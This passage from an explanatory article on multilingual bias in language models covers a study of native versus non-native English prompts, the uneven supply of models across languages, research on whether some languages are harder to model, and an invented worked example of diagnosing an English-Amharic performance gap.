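On the review task, every model did better for non-native writers, and GPT-4o's 7-point gap was much larger than any on the objective tasks. When models misjudged a review by a native speaker, they more often guessed too many stars. About half of GPT-4o's mistakes on reviews by non-native writers were too positive, compared with 60% for native writers and 70% for those who had learned from Western native speakers. Perhaps these writers complained more politely. The result could also be particular to this task,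 which used a single dataset of at most 100 reviews to imitate.

The results on the writing tasks are the hardest to interpret. The researchers gave each model the original dataset's prompt to generate a reference answer, then measured how closely the model's answer to each participant's prompt resembled that reference. Their main measure was BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. In the preprint, all five models scored significantly better for non-native writers when the analysis included several similarity measures, but GPT-4o's BLEU score was 0.47 for both groups.

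These scores measure how closely a prompt follows the original as much as how good the answer is. When asked to paraphrase, native speakers rewrote sentences freely, while non-native speakers kept the structure and swapped in synonyms. A prompt closer to the original will tend to produce an answer closer to the reference, even if it is no better. Most models also did better for native writers on stories and news articles but better for non-native writers on medical articles and paraphrases. In the version published in December 2025, Reusens and colleagues describe the writing tasks as largely unaffected by whether the writer is a native speaker.

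### When the model is told who is writing

The largest effect in the experiment came from adding one instruction, which told the model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. With that instruction, Sonnet's accuracy on non-native writers' prompts for objective tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.63. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the labels, Sonnet scored 0.63 on native writers' prompts and 0.87 on non-native writers' prompts. The drop therefore came from the label, since Sonnet did well on the same prompts without it.

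Part of the reason was that Sonnet answered some English prompts in other languages, such as Spanish, French and Indonesian. Haiku began explaining its choice instead of just stating it, so the scoring program could not always identify its answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the instructions. Some of the lost accuracy thus reflects answers in the wrong form, not necessarily worse judgement, although an answer in Indonesian may still be useless to someone who asked in English.

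The labels had little effect on GPT-4o and Qwen on these tasks, and on the subjective task they had little effect on any model. In another version, the models first had to guess whether the writer was a native speaker, which lowered accuracy for both groups. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 0.85 for native writers and 0.84 for non-native ones, so the extra question lowered accuracy more than the writer's background did. The GPT models gave sensible reasons for their guesses, such as British wording or awkward phrasing.

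The evidence that non-native writers get worse service when they just write a prompt is therefore weak, at least for people with good English. Most participants rated themselves at C1 or C2, the top two levels on the European scale, and the researchers discarded prompts from people who had misunderstood the task. Someone with basic English could fare much worse. The labels are a more practical concern. A company that adds each customer's nationality or native language to the model's instructions should test the same prompts with that information, without it, and with the wrong information.

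### Which languages have models

A model can serve people only if it handles their language at all, so testing needs to start with availability. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. Among languages with at least one model, they estimated

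$$\log M = a + 0.312\,\log S,$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $S$ is the number of speakers and $a$ is a constant. Ten times as many speakers goes with only about twice as many models. The number of speakers explains about 30% of the variation.

Among the exceptions, Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, Wu Chinese has about 80 million speakers and also 10 models, and Chittagonian, spoken in Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Finnish, several Saami languages, Latin and Ancient Greek have unusually many models for their number of speakers. Occhini and colleagues attribute the European advantage largely to public support for minority languages.

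The researchers classed a language as under-resourced if it had more than a million speakers and its number of models fell far enough below what the formula predicts. A cut-off like this will nearly always single out some languages, even if the differences are modest, so the model counts are better evidence than the label.

The number of models for a language falls steeply with its rank $r$, roughly in proportion to $r^{-\alpha}$. For the first 116 languages, $\alpha$ is 0.89, so the language in 100th place has a little over half as many models as the one in 50th. For the rest, $\alpha$ is 1.69, so the language in 400th place has less than a third as many as the one in 200th. Nearly all of the first 116 are official languages of a state or an international body.

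The differences between languages have grown since 2020. In some years English gained as many as 50,000 new models, while languages with very few models, such as Kuanyama (Namibia and Angola) and Wolaytta (Ethiopia), gained about four a year. Many of the English models are probably variants of one another, so the number of useful systems differs less than these figures suggest.

A listing on Hugging Face shows only that someone worked on a language, and the resulting model may be poor. Counting listings can also understate how well a language is served, because speakers of a language with few models of its own can use a large commercial chatbot, as Yoruba speakers with access to Fable 5.2 can. Small languages depend heavily on multilingual models. When Occhini and colleagues counted only single-language models and datasets, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.910 to 0.966.

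### Whether worse service reduces use

If a chatbot works badly in someone's language, they may use it less or not at all. Comparing AI use across countries isn't enough to show this, because a country whose main language has few models may also have low incomes and poor internet access. People there might use AI less even if it worked well in their language.

Income and infrastructure also affect which languages get models. Occhini and colleagues found that socioeconomic and infrastructure conditions helped predict how AI resources for a language would develop, even after accounting for the resources it already had. The causes are hard to separate because poverty can reduce both the supply of models and the demand for them, and low demand gives companies less reason to improve the models.

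Counting the people AI could serve doesn't solve the problem. Occhini and colleagues estimated how many people speak a language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model, and used that number as a proxy for adoption. When a new model lists another language, the estimate can rise by millions before any speakers of that language have tried the model. The estimate can also be too low, because many of the 2,171 languages without a model are spoken in rich places such as California and Queensland, where speakers can often use a chatbot in English.

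A comparison within one country would be more informative. Researchers could survey speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin who have similar incomes, schooling and phone connections, and ask how often they use a chatbot and in which language. They could also give each person the same tasks in their own language and in English. If speakers of the languages that get worse answers more often switch to English or give up, the worse answers are a likely reason. A survey that asked only whether people use AI would miss the burden on those who switch.

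## Finding which choice caused a gap

A developer whose model does worse in Finnish than in English may suspect the training text, the tokenizer or the tuning. But part of the gap might exist because Finnish is harder for a language model to learn. That part would not be design bias, because it would not come from anyone's choices.

### Whether some languages are harder to model

The main suspected cause of the gap is word formation. An English noun usually has two forms, such as "book" and "books", while a Turkish noun has at least 12. Each Turkish form therefore appears less often in the training text, so a model has fewer examples to learn it from.

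Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, tested this idea on speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages. Every model trained on translations of the same speeches. For a text of characters $c_1, c_2, \dots$ they divided the number of bits the model needed by the length of the English version:

$$\frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p(c_i \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})}{\text{number of characters in the English version}}.$$

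The better type of model needed 0.85 bits in English and 1.05 in Finnish. The researchers counted 6 grammatical categories that English marks on its words, such as plural or past tense, and 198 that Finnish marks. Languages with more categories tended to need more bits (correlation 0.59). When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared and Finnish needed slightly fewer bits (0.79) than English (0.83).

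The endings therefore caused most of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how, and Cotterell and colleagues left the question open. Finnish endings may carry extra information, which any model would need extra bits to encode. They may also be predictable from the rest of the sentence, in which case a better model would have predicted them.

Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling*, used 40,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 50 languages and found that the type of word formation predicted how well language models performed. Models did worse on agglutinative languages, which add a separate ending for each piece of meaning, than on fusional ones, which combine several pieces in one ending. In Turkish "koruyacağım" ("I will guard"), one ending marks the future and another marks "I", while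 in Italian "sorveglierò" a single ending marks both. However, these models predicted whole words. When a language expresses "I will guard" in one word, a model has fewer predictions to make but each one is harder, so part of the effect may come from measuring performance per word.

A larger study soon cast doubt on the idea. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added Bible translations, for a total of 69 languages. They modelled the number of bits $y_{ij}$ that sentence $i$ needs in language $j$ as

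$$y_{ij} = n_i \, e^{d_j} \, e^{\varepsilon_{ij}},$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of information in the sentence, $d_j$ is the difficulty of the language and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. On the parliamentary speeches, the correlation between difficulty and the number of grammatical categories was now only about 0.1. German, with 38 categories, was among the hardest languages, and Lithuanian, with 152, was among the easiest. Finnish had become much easier, probably because the models were better tuned.

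For models that use subword tokens, the best predictor of difficulty was the number of different words in the training text. That number tends to be higher in languages with more grammatical categories, so Mielke and colleagues conceded that the original claim might be right. Newer designs have replaced all the models in these three studies.

### Equalising the amount of text

Arnett and Bergen (2024) revisited the question in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, using the transformer design of current models. They first compared small single-language models in 252 languages, matched for the number of training tokens, and the models for agglutinative languages still performed worse.

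Poor tokenization explained little of the gap. Tokenizers split words between the stem and its ending 66% of the time in agglutinative languages and 53% of the time in fusional ones. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. How evenly the tokenizer used its vocabulary accounted for a small part of the gap.

Arnett and Bergen then examined models whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text in each language, so that a language that needs three times as many bytes as English for the same content got three times as many bytes of text. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.077$). They concluded that a language's word formation does not make it harder to model.

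That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a gap of 8% remained. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, point out that chance would produce a gap that large in only one experiment out of 13. The tokenizers, models and set of languages had changed along with the amount of text, and only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests of possible causes.

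Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexity across languages. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a question about playing chess. An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English questions are correct translations, so which model looks better depends on which one the translator chose.

They suggest training pairs of models that share a language, tokenizer, design and test, where only one model in each pair gets the adjusted amount of text. They also offer a new explanation for the gap, which is that the next token may be harder to guess in some languages. Within Finnish words, a token had on average about 7.1 different possible successors, compared with 2.1 in English. They did not test whether this number predicts a model's performance. Lithuanian fits this explanation poorly, because it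 has 6.3 successors per token yet was among the easiest languages for Mielke and colleagues' models.

Adjusting for bytes may also compensate for word formation, because longer words take more bytes. Either way, the language needs more bytes of text to get the same result, and the developer decides whether to provide them.

Researchers can isolate the effect of grammar by changing only the grammar of a language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment with artificial versions of English, some of which had free word order and marked each noun's role with an ending. These versions were harder for translation systems to learn than the fixed-order version when there was little training text. Grammar can therefore affect how hard a language is to learn, at least when training text is scarce, as it is for most of the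 world's languages.

### Where the dispute stands

In their January 2026 review, Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages "rarely reflect intrinsic modeling complexity". They attribute the gaps to interference between languages that share a model's weights, to tokenizers and byte encodings that make text longer in some languages than in others, and to the usual measures of text size, which are inaccurate measures of how much content a model has seen. Their main evidence is that gaps often shrink when researchers equalise these factors.

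A gap can shrink without disappearing. The review relies partly on Arnett and Bergen, and it leaves grammar beyond the word largely unexplained because the evidence on word order is mixed. It also reports no known study of whether long distances between grammatically linked words make a language harder to model. However, Mielke and colleagues had tested this and found a correlation of about 0.5 with difficulty, which was not significant after they corrected for the number of features they had tried. The review includes the caveat that its evidence may not represent endangered languages and those with very little text.

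*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026), published two months later, still describes it as unclear whether models can learn all languages equally well. Design choices have large, demonstrated effects, so they are the better explanation to test first, but nobody has ruled out intrinsic differences between languages.

### Separating the language from the model and the test

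Training new models to find a cause is expensive, so some researchers analyse the scores of existing ones. In *DEPART* (May 2026), Uppadhyay and colleagues did this for seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks that together cover 63 languages. Nine of the benchmarks test understanding, mostly through multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and six test reasoning.

The researchers grouped languages into five tiers by how much text, labelled data and software exist for them. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with three of the models shown separately:

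| Resource tier | All seven models | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-4B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

English is the only language in the top tier, so leaving it out raises the average from 0.42 to 0.60. Some benchmarks don't cover every tier, but the order was the same when the researchers put the scores from each benchmark on a common scale.

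The size of the gap depends on the model. Between the second tier and the fourth, the score rises by 26 points for Qwen3.5-4B and by 2 for Sarvam 105B. If some languages were equally hard for every model, their difficulty could not produce that difference by itself. Sarvam's scores are flat partly because it does poorly in the fourth tier, so this doesn't mean that Sarvam works better for smaller languages than the larger Qwen model does.

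To separate the influences on a score, Uppadhyay and colleagues used a hierarchical model. In its simplest form, the score of model $m$ on test $t$ in language $\ell$ is

$$s_{m,t,\ell} = \mu + \tau_t + u_m + \alpha_\ell + \varepsilon_{m,t,\ell}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $\tau_t$ is how easy the test is, $u_m$ is how strong the model is, $\alpha_\ell$ is how much better or worse models do in that language, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains. The method assumes the language effects follow a bell curve and estimates its width, $\sigma_\alpha$. This pulls the estimate for a language with few scores towards the average, so one odd result can't make the language look extremely hard. The width was 7.8 points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning.

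The researchers then added facts about each language that anyone can look up before running a test. These were its resource tier, its script, its family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The width of the unexplained differences fell to 3.5 and 2.1 points. The share of the variance between languages that these features account for is

$$R^2 = 1-\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{after}}}{\sigma_{\text{before}}}\right)^2.$$

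Allowing for the uncertainty in the widths, the researchers estimated this share at 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning. The 90% intervals are wide, at 57% to 93% for understanding and 73% to 99% for reasoning.

In a fuller version of the analysis, the strongest predictor was the similarity between a model's internal representations of a language and of English. To measure this, the researchers gave each model the same sentences in both languages and recorded the numbers in its middle layer. Similarity is high when sentences that are close together in the English representation are also close together in the other language's. A rise of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with 6.5 more points on understanding and 9.4 more on reasoning. The shares of 79% and 92% were calculated without this predictor.

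### Why prediction is not enough

These features predict where models will do badly, but they don't show whether the language or the design is responsible. A script may predict low scores because it is hard to learn or because tokenizers cut it into small pieces. If most developers train mainly on English and build their tokenizers from similar text, model after model will do badly on the same languages, just as they would if those languages were intrinsically hard.

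The shares may also be too high. When only one language in the data uses a script, the estimated effect of the script can include the effects of anything else unusual about that language. In a separate set of text generation tests, nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language, and the calculation failed completely. The main analysis covers far more languages, so the problem should be smaller there.

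As a check, the researchers used another method to predict scores they had held back, and it was off by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. But they held back a language's scores on only one benchmark at a time, so the program usually had that language's scores on other benchmarks. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the features would predict scores for a completely new language.

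Similarity to English is even harder to interpret. A model that has learned a language well will probably represent a sentence much as it represents the English translation, so the similarity may result from good performance rather than cause it. Both could also result from more training text. Similarity and resource level overlap as predictors. When the researchers left similarity out, the estimated effect of one standard deviation in resource level rose from 2.2 to 3.8 points on understanding and from 3.7 to 5.7 on reasoning.

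Training mostly on English may lead a model to organise its representations around English, which would explain why English is the reference point. In a model trained mainly on Chinese, similarity to Chinese might predict scores just as well, but the study measured only similarity to English.

Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, but they recommend making a model's representations of a sentence and its translation more similar to narrow gaps. A developer could test that advice by training two copies of a model on the same translated sentence pairs and rewarding only one copy for representing the two sentences in each pair similarly. If the rewarded copy then did better than the unrewarded one in the other language, similarity would be a cause.

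In the same analysis, the number of tokens per word had no clear effect on reasoning scores overall, but its estimated effect varied between models by about 6 points in either direction. A developer therefore can't rely on the average across models and would need to measure the effect in their own.

### Tracing one gap

Suppose a developer's chat model answers 85% of 500 reading questions correctly in English and 61% of the same questions in Amharic. All the numbers in this example are invented. To find the cause of the 24-point gap, the developer starts with the checks that take the least work.

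The test may be faulty. An Amharic speaker checks all 500 questions, including those the model got right. Dropping only the bad questions that the model missed would inflate its score. The speaker finds 30 mistranslated questions. The model had got 5 of these right in Amharic and 25 in English. The scoring program also rejected 15 correct Amharic answers over differences in spelling. After these corrections, the model has 400 of 470 questions right in English and 315 in Amharic, or 85% and 67%. Faults in the test account for 6 of the 24 points in the original gap. If the gap had disappeared, the developer could have stopped here and repaired the test.

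The developer next finds that the Amharic passages take 3.2 times as many tokens as the English ones, so some might not fit in the context window. The gap is 17 points on short passages and 19 on long ones. A much larger gap on long passages would have suggested that the window was the cause, but this difference is too small to mean much. The token count still matters for training, because the model has seen less Amharic content than its number of Amharic tokens suggests. The tokenizer and the amount of training text are therefore both possible causes, but neither is confirmed.

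The developer then tests the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage. Every checkpoint gets the same questions with the same worked examples, since a pretrained model may not follow instructions:

| Checkpoint | English | Amharic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 70% | 57% | 13 points |
| After instruction tuning | 84% | 66% | 18 points |
| After preference tuning | 85% | 67% | 18 points |

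The gap was thirteen points before any tuning, and instruction tuning added five. If both languages had scored near zero before tuning, as in the guessing game in three Englishes, the first row would have meant little. If users get a compressed version of the model, the developer should test that version too.

Instruction tuning takes little enough compute to repeat at full size, so the developer runs it again from the same pretrained checkpoint, replacing 5,000 English examples with Amharic ones and changing nothing else. The Amharic score rises from 66% to 70%, and the English score stays at 84%. The language mix of the tuning examples therefore accounts for about four of the five points. If the Amharic score had stayed at 66%, the developer would have suspected that tuning had only exposed a weakness from pretraining.

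To find the cause of the other 13 points, the developer has to retrain, using models with 1 billion weights. Models this small often score close to chance on benchmarks, so the developer measures bits per byte on held-out Amharic text. Results from several runs that differ only in random seed have a standard deviation of 0.003. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the developer ignores differences below 0.008. Meister and colleagues used a similar threshold when they compared tokenizers.

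The developer now varies the tokenizer and the amount of Amharic text, separately and together (lower is better):

| | Current tokenizer | Tokenizer with more Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Current amount of Amharic text | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Twice as much Amharic text | 0.655 | 0.630 |

Doubling the text helps with either tokenizer. The new tokenizer makes no clear difference with the current amount of text but improves the score by 0.025 when the text is doubled. A developer who had changed only the tokenizer would have rejected it, even though it helps once the model has enough text to learn its longer tokens.

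Even a simple change like this one can alter several things at once. If the number of training tokens stays the same, a tokenizer with longer Amharic tokens lets the model train on more Amharic text. The developer should therefore run the comparison once with equal tokens, to measure the overall effect under a fixed training budget, and once with equal text, to isolate the tokenizer's effect. Extra Amharic text can also displace text in other languages, so the developer should check the model's performance in those languages too.

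Some causes can't be fully separated. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examined models that convert informal spelling to standard spelling. With the amount of data held fixed, accuracy still fell once a model covered more than a handful of languages, so data volume doesn't explain the drop. But each added language left every language with fewer weights and less training, and increased the interference between languages. The researchers therefore treated these three effects as a single cause.

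If neither the text nor the tokenizer had mattered in the Amharic example, the developer would have tested the filters and the model's size next. Intrinsic difficulty becomes a serious explanation only when such changes fail to close the gap, and even then the model's design might suit English better than Amharic.

The results from the small models identify a cause but don't show how many of the 13 points it explains, because bits per byte can't be converted into correct answers. To find out, the developer can continue pretraining the full model on more Amharic text and repeat the reading test. The developer probably can't adopt the new tokenizer until the next model.

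People outside the company can check the test and can usually count the tokens. They can compare training stages only if the company has released the checkpoints, and they can rarely repeat the training.
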